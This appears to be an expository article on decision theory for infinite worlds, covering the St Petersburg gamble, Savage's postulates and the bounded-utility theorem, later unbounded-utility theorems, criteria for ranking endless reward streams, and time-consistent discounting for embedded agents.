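# Decision theory for infinite worlds: unbounded goals and agents that are part of their world

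## What finiteness does in decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard version, expected utility theory, works well on finite problems, which have finitely many options, outcomes and time steps. Decision theory for infinite worlds is the study of how much of this theory still works without those limits. The world may last forever, the agent's goal may have no upper limit, and the agent may be a small part of the world it acts on. An early example of the difficulty dates from 1713, when Nicolaus Bernoulli described the St Petersburg gamble, whose prizes are all finite but whose average prize is infinite.

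### Choosing by expected utility

The umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* supplies most of the vocabulary. A walker has two options, taking an umbrella or leaving it at home. The three possible outcomes are that she ends up dry but burdened with the umbrella, wet, or dry with her hands free. Each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how strongly she prefers it. The utilities are 5 for dry and burdened, 0 for wet, and 10 for dry and free. The probability of rain is 0.6.

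The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The theory's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, so she should take the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose the three outcomes had utilities of 4, 2 and 8. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so the advice is now to leave it. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes the advice, but other changes can.

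Most agents choose more than once and learn something in between, so they need a policy, a rule for what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat a deterministic policy as a function from histories to actions, where a history is everything the agent has done and perceived so far. If the walker gets a forecast that is right nine times out of ten in either weather, she has four policies, because there are two possible forecasts and two options. The sensible policy is to take the umbrella only after a forecast of rain. The probability of a rain forecast is 0.58, and the probability of a correct dry forecast is 0.36, so the policy is worth 0.58 × 5 + 0.36 × 10 = 6.5. Without the forecast she could do no better than 5.

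### The four jobs

Finiteness does four separate jobs in a calculation like this one, and a problem can lose one of them while it keeps the rest.

When there are finitely many outcomes, every expected utility is finite, because a sum of finitely many finite numbers is finite. With infinitely many outcomes, the sum may not converge to a finite number. If each outcome adds 1 to the sum, it grows without bound, and if the outcomes alternately add 1 and −1, it never settles on a value. But if all the utilities lie between two fixed numbers, the expected utility does too, even with infinitely many outcomes.

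An agent with finitely many options always has a best one, or several that tie for best. The agent can find one by comparing two options, keeping the better, and comparing it with the next until none are left. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, show how much ordinary reasoning depends on there being a best option. In one example, someone is choosing an outfit, and the green trousers go better with every combination of the other clothes than any other trousers do. If some outfit is best, it must include the green trousers, because any outfit without them would be improved by switching to them. With infinitely many outfits there may be no best one, so this argument can fail.

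Their example of a choice without a best option is an offer of any finite number of years of life. Whatever number a person names, the next one up is better. If extra years add less and less, so that utility approaches an upper limit without reaching it, there is still no best number, but a large enough one comes as close to the limit as anyone could want.

A last time step lets the agent plan backwards from the end. Suppose someone has three days to sell a bicycle. One buyer comes each day and offers 40 or 100 with equal probability, and an unsold bicycle is worth nothing. On the third day the seller should accept either offer, which makes that day worth 70 on average. On the second day she should refuse 40, because waiting is worth 70, and this makes the second day worth (100 + 70) / 2 = 85. On the first day she should again refuse 40, and the whole sale is worth (100 + 85) / 2 = 92.5.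 Each day's value depends on the next day's, so the calculation could not start without a last day. Wyeth and Hutter's formula for the best policy has the same structure, with a last step *m* at its innermost point. They note that discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights, can extend the formula to an endless future.

Fourth, an agent can in principle model the whole of a finite world. A world of ten switches, each on or off, has 1,024 possible states, and an agent with enough memory can list them all and work out what each of its options does in each state. In practice this soon becomes impossible, since three hundred switches have more states than the observable universe has atoms. It also tacitly assumes that the agent's memory is larger than the world.

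### Unbounded is not the same as infinite

On the definition that Arntzenius and colleagues use, an agent has unbounded utility if, for every number *n*, it assigns some state of the world a utility greater than *n*. No outcome has to be infinitely good, just as every whole number is finite even though there is no largest one.

Utility can also be bounded in an infinite world. Someone whose only wish is to see the sea once has a utility of 0 or 1, even if the world never ends. Utility can stay below a ceiling even when the goal is open-ended, meaning that more of it can always be achieved. This happens, for example, if each extra year of life adds enough less than the one before.

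Replacing an unbounded utility scale with a bounded one can change an agent's choices, even when more units are still better. Suppose the utility of *n* units is 1 − 1/2ⁿ instead of *n*, so that it rises with *n* but never reaches 1. Offer the agent one unit for certain, or an even chance of three units or none. On the original scale, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.5 and the sure unit has a utility of 1. On the bounded scale, the values are 0.4375 and 0.5, so the agent now prefers the sure unit. A bound on utility is therefore a claim about what the agent should prefer, and it needs an argument.

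### Agents inside their world

The walker with the umbrella makes decisions that do not affect the rain, and the rain does not change her preferences. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the pure form of this separation with Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

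Their second character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, meaning that she is inside the environment she is trying to improve. She differs from Alexei in four ways. She has no clean input and output channels, she is smaller than the world, she can reason about and change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Wyeth and Hutter use the same comparison and stress that the player assumes nothing in the game can overwrite his policy. An embedded agent cannot assume this, because the world can damage, alter or copy it.

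Finiteness no longer does its fourth job when the agent is smaller than the world, even if the world is finite. If five of the ten switches make up the agent, it has only 32 possible states, so it cannot have a different one for each of the world's 1,024 states. Choosing also becomes harder to define. Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the input with the best output. But Demski and Garrabrant observe that Emmy's action is one more fact about her environment, and that it is unclear what it means to compare it with actions she will not take.

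Some theories of embedded agents reintroduce the missing knowledge as an assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents with beliefs about entire universes, including their own actions. It proves that such an agent's beliefs come to match the truth if its initial beliefs gave some weight to the true universe, which contains the agent itself. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that was best according to its initial beliefs, similarly requires those beliefs to cover every situation that could arise.

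### A machine that can always build more

An imaginary machine combines all of these difficulties. Its goal is to make as many units as possible of something that lasts forever. At each step it can use its capacity either to make units or to build more capacity. It starts with the capacity to make one unit per step, and each step spent building doubles that capacity, without limit. The number of units it has made is always finite but has no upper bound, and there is no last step from which to plan backwards. The machine is also embedded in its world. The capacity it builds becomes part of it, so each step of building changes the agent that makes the next decision.

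A theory can fail for this machine because it cannot compare two plans. Suppose one plan makes a unit at every step forever, and another spends the first step building and then makes two units at every step forever. After three steps the first plan has produced three units and the second four, and the second plan's lead keeps growing. Yet both totals are infinite, so a rule based only on totals cannot rank one plan above the other. Gambles with infinite expected value cause the same problem. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many decision theorists have concluded from such gambles that unbounded utility is irrational, while others accept unbounded utility and rank the gambles without assigning them numerical expected values.

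A theory can also rank every pair of plans without any plan being best. Suppose the machine may make units during only one step, after which its owner dismantles it. If it builds for ten steps beforehand, it makes 1,024 units, and if it builds for eleven, it makes 2,048. Every plan has a finite value, so the plans can all be ranked, but building for one more step always yields more units.

In the worst case, a theory approves every step of a plan whose overall result is bad. Suppose the same machine decides at each step whether to start its one production run or keep building. One more step of building would double the run, so it builds, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. It builds for ever and makes nothing, the worst possible result. Arntzenius and colleagues tell a similar story about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends one day in Hell.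 Each evening, before he can collect, God offers two more days of Heaven for one more day of Hell. He accepts every time, for the same good reason, and spends eternity in Hell. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls this pattern "discontinuity at infinity". A series of choices, each backed by a plausible principle, converges on a choice whose utility is far below the value that the series was approaching. The machine's successive choices have values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, but the choice they converge on, building for ever, has value 0.

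When the machine should stop investing depends on details such as how fast its capacity grows and how long it can count on lasting. We can state what a theory should deliver as five tests that don't depend on these details.

1. On finite problems the theory should agree with the finite theory. A rule that handles the machine but gives the walker bad advice about her umbrella has bought its success too dearly.

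2. It should rank the plans that matter. A ranking of every conceivable pair may be out of reach, but a theory that cannot prefer two units per step to one, at the price of a single step's delay, is of little use to the machine.

3. It should give advice where no plan is best. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in such cases we stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices by how rational they are, so that asking for two years of life is better than asking for one. If utility has a ceiling, they would add the vague advice to pick a large number. If it has none, they think even this is unavailable unless someone sets an arbitrary threshold. For the machine with one production run, a bare ranking amounts to being told that later is always better, and that is how it came to make nothing.

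4. Its advice should remain stable when the agent reasons about its own later choices. The man in Purgatory never asked which offers he would go on to accept. But asking is not always enough. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent who cannot bind itself to a plan may foresee the disaster, reason faultlessly at each step and be ruined all the same, and they see no fault in the theory when that happens. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other disputes in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

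5. A finite machine should be able to use it. Demski and Garrabrant make a fair point against applying this too strictly, since an idealised theory can explain something without anyone ever running it. They add that an idealisation can also drift too far from the thing it was meant to explain. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a case where the gap has narrowed. A program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate does cooperate with a copy of itself, but in its original form it searches through proofs of unlimited length. A later version stops at a fixed length, and two copies of it still cooperate if the limit is high enough. How high that has to be is an open problem.

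## Infinite expected values and the axioms that exclude them

On 9 September 1713 Nicolaus Bernoulli sent some problems about games of chance to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Two of them, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), concern a player who throws an ordinary die until it shows a six. In the first, he wins one coin if the six comes on the first throw, two if it comes on the second, three on the third, and so on. It takes six throws on average to get a six, so his expected winnings are six coins. In the next problem the prizes instead follow one of four series: 1, 2, 4, 8; 1, 3, 9, 27; 1, 4, 9, 16; or 1, 8, 27, 64, each continuing in the same way.

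If the prizes are square numbers, the game pays 66 coins on average, and if they are cubes it pays 1,086. With doubling prizes the average is infinite, because each further throw multiplies the probability by 5/6 and the prize by 2, so each term in the sum is 5/3 as large as the one before. Yet at the tenth throw the cube prize is 1,000 coins and the doubling prize is only 512. Large prizes are therefore not enough for an infinite average; they must also keep growing fast enough to offset their shrinking probabilities.

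### The St Petersburg gamble

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the version that is now standard. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars if this takes *n* flips. Heads on the first flip has a probability of 1/2 and pays $2, so it adds $1 to the expected value. Heads on the second flip adds 1/4 × $4 = $1. Every later possibility also adds $1, so the sum grows without limit, and a player who goes by expected value should pay any price for a ticket. But she would win $4 or less three times out of four, and more than $1,000 only once in 512 games. Every possible prize is finite, so this rule ranks the gamble above each of its possible outcomes.

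Most of this value lies in prizes that no casino could pay. If the game stops after 30 flips, when the prize is a little over a billion dollars, its expected value is only $30. Capping the game this way doesn't help a theory that is meant to cover unbounded goals.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the classic answer in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, after which the gamble is named. His essay, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), opens with the rule mathematicians then accepted, that a gamble is worth the average of its possible gains. He proposed averaging the utility of the gains instead, and assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that doubling one's money adds the same utility at any level of wealth. The table works this out for a player who owns nothing else, using base-2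 logarithms.

| First heads on flip | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Utility of prize | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $16 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $32 | 1 | 5 | 0.156 |

The last column adds up to 2 if we continue it forever. This is the utility of $4, so the gamble is exactly as good for her as $4 in hand. On the same theory, someone with $1,000 should pay up to about $11 to play, and a millionaire up to about $21. The Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer had made a similar proposal in 1728, using the square root of the prize instead of the logarithm, which makes the gamble as good as a sure $5.83.

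Both answers depend on the size of the prizes. Cramer's answer fails if the casino pays 4ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ. The square roots of the new prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each possibility again adds 1 to the expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli's answer fails if the prizes grow faster still, to $4, $16, $256, $65,536, about $4.3 billion and so on. Their base-2 logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on, so the expected utility is again infinite.

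The same construction works for any utility that has no upper limit, however slowly it rises. Some outcome has a utility of at least 2, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on. A gamble that gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, credits the mathematician Karl Menger with seeing the underlying problem in 1934.

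### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Daniel Bernoulli took it for granted that people should maximise their average, or expected, utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived this rule from conditions on preferences alone. *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) uses three such conditions. First, the agent ranks all gambles consistently, with ties allowed. Second, if it prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same third gamble into both in the same proportion doesn't change that preference (independence). Third, if one gamble is worse than a second and the second is worse than a third, some mixture of the worst and the best is as good as the middle one (continuity). An agent that meets these conditions ranks gambles by expected utility, on a scale that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

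The proof also gives a way to measure utility. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0 and getting a biscuit a utility of 1. The utility of any better outcome is then 1/p, where p is the chance of getting it, with nothing otherwise, that is exactly as good as a biscuit for certain. If p is one in a thousand, for example, the utility is 1,000. Continuity requires p to be above zero for each outcome, but it allows p to get as close to zero as we like across different outcomes. An agent with an endless series of better and better outcomes, for which p is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, therefore meets all three conditions and has unbounded utility.

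However, the theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the St Petersburg gamble has infinitely many. Independence lets us build complicated gambles out of simple ones, but no finite number of mixing steps leads from finite gambles to an infinite one. The axioms for finite gambles therefore allow two agents to agree about every finite gamble even if one would give up anything for a St Petersburg ticket and the other would give up nothing.

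### Savage's seven postulates

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent already knows the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences. Fishburn calls the result the "most brilliant axiomatic theory of utility ever developed".

Besides outcomes, the theory has states of the world, one of which is the true one. An act assigns an outcome to every state. A set of states is an event, such as rain tomorrow. Savage's postulates, in the version that Fishburn uses, come to this in plain words:

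- **P1.** The agent ranks all acts from worse to better, with ties allowed and without circles.
- **P2.** Its preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they give different outcomes.
- **P3.** A better outcome is still better when the agent gets it only in some event, provided it regards that event as possible.
- **P4.** Which of two events it would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
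- **P5.** At least one outcome is better than some other.
- **P6.** If one act is better than another, then for any outcome the agent can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that putting that outcome into either act there would not change the preference.
- **P7.** If, within some event, the agent prefers an act to every single outcome that a second act could give there, it must not prefer the second act within that event. The same holds with better and worse exchanged.

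Under P7, for example, a traveller who would rather go to Rome than to any of the possible destinations of a mystery trip shouldn't prefer the mystery trip. The postulate seems hard to object to.

Savage derives probabilities from preferences between bets. An agent that would rather have a prize depend on event B than on event A treats B as more probable. P6 makes events so finely divisible that the agent can split any event in any proportion, and its betting preferences then determine exactly one probability for each event. Savage could then recover von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so expected utility, for acts with finitely many outcomes. These steps use only P1 to P6. P7 extends expected utility to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

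### Why the postulates force a bound

When Savage wrote his book, he believed that his postulates allowed unbounded utility. Fishburn reports that he and Savage found the mistake some years later, while working on a related theory. The proof in Fishburn's book, which he describes as essentially Savage's, assumes that utility has no upper limit and derives a contradiction.

1. P6 guarantees that the agent can find separate events B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A series of coin flips would provide them.

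2. Since utility is unbounded, there are outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. For simplicity, suppose that they have exactly these utilities. Let *f* be the act that gives the first outcome in B₁, the second in B₂, and so on. This is a St Petersburg gamble in utility.

3. The act *f* is better than every outcome. To show this for an outcome with a utility of 100, replace every prize in *f* above 2¹⁰⁰ by the prize worth 2¹⁰⁰. The capped act has only finitely many outcomes, so the finite theory applies, and its expected utility is 101. It is therefore better than the outcome worth 100. By P7 the original act is at least as good as the capped one, because they differ only where *f* gives something better than the cap. A higher cap deals with any other outcome in the same way.

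4. Let *g* be the same act as *f*, except that in B₁ it gives an outcome with a utility of 4 instead of 2. By the reasoning of step 3, *g* is also better than every outcome.

5. Now compare the two acts. Every outcome that *g* could give is worse than *f*, so by P7 the agent must not prefer *g*. Every outcome that *f* could give is worse than *g*, so it must not prefer *f* either. The two acts tie.

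6. But *f* and *g* differ only in B₁, which has a probability of 1/2, and there *g* gives the better outcome. By P2 and P3 the agent must prefer *g*. This contradicts the tie.

Utility is therefore bounded above, and a symmetric argument shows that it is also bounded below. Wakker notes that Kenneth Arrow found the same result in 1971 for similar axioms.

The contradiction arises only if *f* and *g* are both acts that the agent ranks. Savage's setup counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, and P1 requires the agent to rank all acts. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, traces the bound to this full domain of acts together with the condition that the states divide into infinitely many events the agent regards as possible. That condition is hard to deny if one accepts that a coin can be fair, since the first heads may come on any flip,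 so the full domain is the premise to examine.

### Irrational goals or too many acts

Some people conclude from the theorem that unbounded utility is irrational. This follows if rationality requires all of Savage's conditions, since an agent with unbounded utility violates at least one of them. Another argument for this conclusion, from the philosopher Vann McGee and outlined in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, is that a bookmaker can exploit such agents with sets of bets.

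Fishburn distinguishes axioms that serve as criteria of consistency from axioms that make structural or simplifying assumptions. P2 is a good candidate for a criterion of consistency, since an agent that violates it lets irrelevant states affect its choice. The full domain of acts is a structural assumption. The walker with the umbrella faces two states, rain and dry weather, and three outcomes, which makes nine functions from states to outcomes. One of them leaves her wet in dry weather and dry with her hands free in the rain. She has only two real options, and nobody would call her inconsistent for having no opinion about the other seven functions. Ranking them would do her no harm, but with infinitely many events the same assumption creates the acts *f* and *g*. The theorem thus shows only that unbounded utility conflicts with Savage's consistency conditions for an agent that has to rank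 every conceivable act. Showing that unbounded utility is irrational would take a further argument that a rational agent has to rank them all.

The opposite conclusion is that the axioms are too strong. The online essay *Utility need not be bounded* accepts the theorem as valid and infers that Savage's system is flawed. Earlier writers had mostly blamed P6 and P7 for the bound on utility, but Wakker blames the requirement that all acts be completely ranked. He agrees with the game theorist Robert Aumann that completeness is the most questionable condition in decision theory, and adds that he knows of no sensible complete ranking of acts with infinite expected utility.

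An agent can face a St Petersburg gamble without anyone offering it one, so the common defence of this view, that nobody needs a preference about the gamble because nobody could ever offer it, is too quick. Suppose the machine that doubles its capacity with each step of building expects its owner to order a single production run at some point. It gives a probability of 1/2 to an order after one step, 1/4 after two, 1/8 after three, and so on. For each n, it therefore gives a probability of 1/2ⁿ to producing 2ⁿ units, which is the St Petersburg gamble. A theory that excludes the gamble from its domain cannot advise the machine on whether to accept this arrangement, so the smaller domain is easy to defend only for agents whose beliefs never lead them outside it.

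There is some case for giving up P7 instead, to keep the full domain and unbounded utility. Imagine two St Petersburg tickets on the same series of coin flips, one of which always pays one unit of utility more than the other. Anyone would choose the better ticket. But each of its possible payments is finite, and so worse than the other ticket as a whole, which means that an agent who satisfies P7 cannot prefer the better ticket. P7 compares an act with the outcomes of another act one at a time, which works well for trips to Rome but poorly for gambles that are better than all their outcomes. Without P7, however, the agent has only P1 to P6, which give it expected utility for acts with finitely many outcomes but, as with von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent, no general rule for other acts.

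### Theorems on a smaller domain

Several later theorems allow unbounded utility and keep expected utility for some acts with infinitely many outcomes, but they cover fewer acts or leave some pairs of acts unranked. *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* (Toulet 1986) removes the bound on utility by no longer requiring that the agent's decisions be completely ordered. Wakker found many problems still open in that approach, including the case where utility is unbounded both above and below.

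Wakker's own theorem starts from a flexible set of acts. The set must contain all acts with finitely many outcomes and, for every other act in it, some truncated versions of that act, in which a ceiling replaces the very good outcomes or a floor replaces the very bad ones. P1, P4 and P5 are unchanged, except that P1 applies to fewer acts. P2, P3 and P6 need to hold only for acts with finitely many outcomes, and a related condition replaces P7. Wakker then adds two conditions. The first is that each act must be exactly as good as some act with finitely many outcomes. The second, which he calls truncation-continuity, is that if an act is better than some act with finitely many outcomes, it must still be better after a sufficiently high ceiling has cut off its best outcomes, with a matching condition for floors.

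Requiring a finite equivalent excludes the St Petersburg gamble. Any act with finitely many outcomes has a finite expected utility, say 50, but the gamble is worth 51 even with its prizes capped at 2⁵⁰, so no such act can be equivalent to it. Truncation-continuity requires that some capped version of an act come close to it in value. Under both conditions, the agent ranks all the acts in the domain by expected utility, which is always finite, though utility itself may be unbounded. The theorem covers the usual statistical distributions, such as a normal distribution over utilities, which has no largest or smallest value.

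Truncation-continuity is attractive partly because it refers only to preferences. Savage's method derives utility from preferences, so a theorem in his style can't begin by admitting only acts with finite expected utility, because the agent has no utility function yet. Wakker's conditions select the right acts without mentioning a utility function.

Cassese needs an even smaller domain, which does not have to include all acts with finitely many outcomes. He begins with two given utility functions, one for acts and one for outcomes, and asks when they fit together. His condition, coherence, concerns weighted combinations of acts. If one combination gives at least as much utility as another in every state, its value must be at least as high. Given a mild assumption about the domain, he proves that coherence holds exactly when the value of each act *f* has the form

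V(*f*) = Φ(u(*f*)) + ∫ u(*f*) d*m*.

The second term is ordinary expected utility under a probability *m*, and the proof shows that it is finite. The first term, Φ, is zero for every act whose utilities are bounded. Cassese calls it a bubble, by analogy with asset prices. Consider an act that yields a utility of 2ⁿ with probability 1/4ⁿ for each *n* from 1 upwards, and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A coherent agent could still value it at 1.5, even though every capped version is worth less than 1. The extra 0.5 comes from the infinite tail as a whole, not from any particular prize in it. Truncation-continuity would exclude this valuation, because the agent prefers the uncapped act, but none of the capped versions, to a sure utility of 1.2.

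None of these theorems assigns a value to the St Petersburg gamble. Wakker left the ranking of acts with infinite or undefined expected utility to future research, but thought a criterion from the economics of growth looked promising. This criterion takes the difference in utility between two acts in each state and then adds up the differences, instead of subtracting one infinite total from another. The acts *f* and *g* in Fishburn's proof differ only by 2 units of utility in an event of probability 1/2, so the criterion ranks *g* higher by exactly 1.

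## How to value an endless future or an infinite world

The criterion that Wakker found promising comes from economists, who devised it for infinite sums over time rather than over possible outcomes. The problem goes back to 1928, when the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. The answer depends on how we weigh the enjoyments of people alive now against those of later generations, which may continue without end. Ramsey refused to give later enjoyments less weight. According to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007), he held that any argument for favouring one generation over another arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination".

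Without discounting, totals are of little use for comparing endless plans. As with the machine's two plans, 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … both grow past every finite number, so their totals cannot rank them. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a highest attainable level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and looking for the plan that falls short of it by the smallest total amount. If Bliss is 1 per period, a plan that yields 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on falls short by 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. This method requires a highest level, so it does not work for the machine that can always double its capacity.

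### Koopmans's axioms

In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived impatience from conditions on an agent's preferences between endless streams. A stream here is a list of utilities, one for each time step. Roughly, his conditions require that a number represent the value of each stream, and that streams that differ only slightly at every step get nearly the same number. What happens at the first step must matter. The agent's ranking of first steps must not depend on what follows, and its ranking of what follows must not depend on the first step. If two streams share a first step, deleting it and moving everything else one step earlier must leave their ranking unchanged (stationarity). Finally, there must be a best stream and a worst one.

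Koopmans proved that such an agent must be impatient over at least part of the range of streams. Under a stronger independence condition, the value of a stream is a discounted sum, *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

We can see why by assuming that value is a weighted sum of the entries. Stationarity then makes each weight equal to the previous weight times a constant γ. If γ were 1 or more, the stream (1, 1, 1, …) would have no finite value, so γ must be less than 1. Impatience therefore follows from stationarity and the requirement that value be finite, without any premise about whether later people matter less.

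Axioms for finite sequences do not have this consequence. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh (2022) add to the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms the condition that an agent's past does not affect how it compares gambles over what happens next. The value of a sequence is then the reward of its first transition plus a positive multiplier times the value of the rest. The multiplier can differ between transitions and can exceed 1. For endless sequences, they define value as a limit and note that the limit may not exist, so some policies cannot be compared.

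### Four criteria on the same streams

Discounting is one of four standard ways to compare streams. The second is the long-run average, which ranks a stream higher if its average utility per step eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount. The third, overtaking, ranks a stream higher if its running total stays ahead from some time on. Zame's version also requires that the lead not shrink towards zero. The fourth goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who in 1962 looked for policies that are best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Applied to streams, Blackwell's criterion ranks a stream higher if its discounted sum is higher for all such factors. Zame calls this the patient limit.

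The table gives the preferred stream in four pairs, with the discounted sums in brackets.

| First stream | Second stream | Discounting, γ = 0.9 | Long-run average | Overtaking | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | first (10 and 9) | equal | first | first |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 2, 2, 2, … | second (10 and 18) | second | second | second |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 0, … | first (1 and 0.9) | equal | equal | first |
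| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | first (5.26 and 4.74) | equal | no ranking | first |

In the first pair, the second stream loses one unit and never recovers it. This loss doesn't change the long-run average, and neither would losing the first million units. Even losing a unit at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever would leave the average at 1. An agent that cares only about the average therefore has no reason to start useful work today instead of in a million years.

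In the second pair, the machine either produces at once or builds for one step first. Overtaking ranks building higher because its running total is ahead from the third step onwards. A discounting agent prefers building only if γ is above 1/2. Discounting also gives the distant future almost no weight. With γ = 0.9, one unit now is worth more than a billion units at step 200.

The third pair separates overtaking from Blackwell's criterion. The running totals are equal from the second step on, so overtaking ranks the two equally, but the earlier unit has the higher discounted value for every γ below 1. Blackwell's criterion is therefore slightly impatient. Zame lists the patient limit among the criteria that treat all times alike, but it does so only if we also require that the advantage does not vanish as γ approaches 1.

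In the fourth pair, the first stream's lead alternates between 1 and 0, so neither stream stays ahead. The discounted difference is 1/(1 + γ), which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1, so Blackwell's criterion favours the first stream even with the stricter requirement.

For streams with bounded utilities, the last three criteria never favour opposite streams, provided that overtaking takes Zame's form. If one stream has a lasting lead in the average, its lead in the running total grows without limit, so overtaking favours it too. The discounted difference between two streams is a weighted average of the running leads, and as γ approaches 1 the weight moves to later and later steps. If the lead eventually stays above some fixed positive amount, Blackwell's criterion must agree with overtaking. The two can disagree if the lead shrinks towards zero. For example, if the running leads are −1, 0.2,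 0.1, 0.05 and so on, the first stream stays ahead from the second step, but the leads add up to −0.6, so Blackwell's criterion favours the other stream.

All three can still fail to rank a pair of streams. Suppose two streams alternate in receiving one unit per step. The first receives it for one step, the second for the next ten, the first for the next hundred, the second for the next thousand, and so on. With γ = 0.9 the second stream has the higher discounted sum, 5.9 against 4.1. With γ = 0.99 the first has it, 58 against 42, and with γ = 0.999 the second has it again, 576 against 424. The order keeps switching as γ approaches 1, so neither stream stays ahead for all discount factors close enough to 1.

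Blackwell's criterion can always compare two streams that both eventually settle into a repeating pattern, because their discounted difference changes sign only finitely often. A machine and world that together have finitely many states and involve no chance always produce such streams, because they must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat from there.

If the machine that builds without limit alternates between building and producing, its output is 0, 2, 0, 4, 0, 8 and so on. The discounted sum of this output is infinite for every γ above about 0.71, so Blackwell's criterion has no finite sum to compare. A discount factor guarantees finite values only when rewards have a ceiling or grow slowly enough. Overtaking can still rank the plan against others because it compares running totals, which stay finite at every step.

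### Discounting that reverses plans

An agent that discounts may also change its mind just because time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, produces this pattern. If the multiple is 1 per day, the $110 is worth 110/32 = 3.44 at first, compared with 100/31 = 3.23 for the $100. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55 and the $100 is worth 100.

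Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different list of weights at every age. They prove that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when each later list is proportional to the original one over the steps that remain. If the ratio between two weights changes, we can offer the agent a choice between rewards at those two times, sized so that the old weights favour one and the new weights favour the other, so the agent abandons its plan.

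In most discounting schemes, a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that the only consistent scheme of this kind is geometric discounting, in which every step of delay multiplies the weight by the same γ. Lattimore and Hutter derive his result from theirs. Caring equally about every step up to a fixed date is also consistent, though a reward's weight then depends on its date rather than its delay. Always caring equally about the next *H* steps is inconsistent.

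The worst case concerns an agent that considers only the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At the first step it waits, planning to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it waits again, now planning to collect 3/4 at the third. It waits for ever and receives nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, so it plans to collect at the third step and does so.

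The outcome resembles that of the machine that never stops building, but here the cause is the agent's weights, which change as it moves through time. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead have the same kind of weights. Lattimore and Hutter report that these programs seem to run into serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

Small departures from consistency do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured by the agent's initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights plus a remainder from the distant future. Rounding errors in a geometric scheme therefore cannot cause a large loss. They also show that an agent that knows its weights will change has a rational policy, which they find by treating its later selves as players in a game. Such an agent may give up some reward to bind itself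 in advance.

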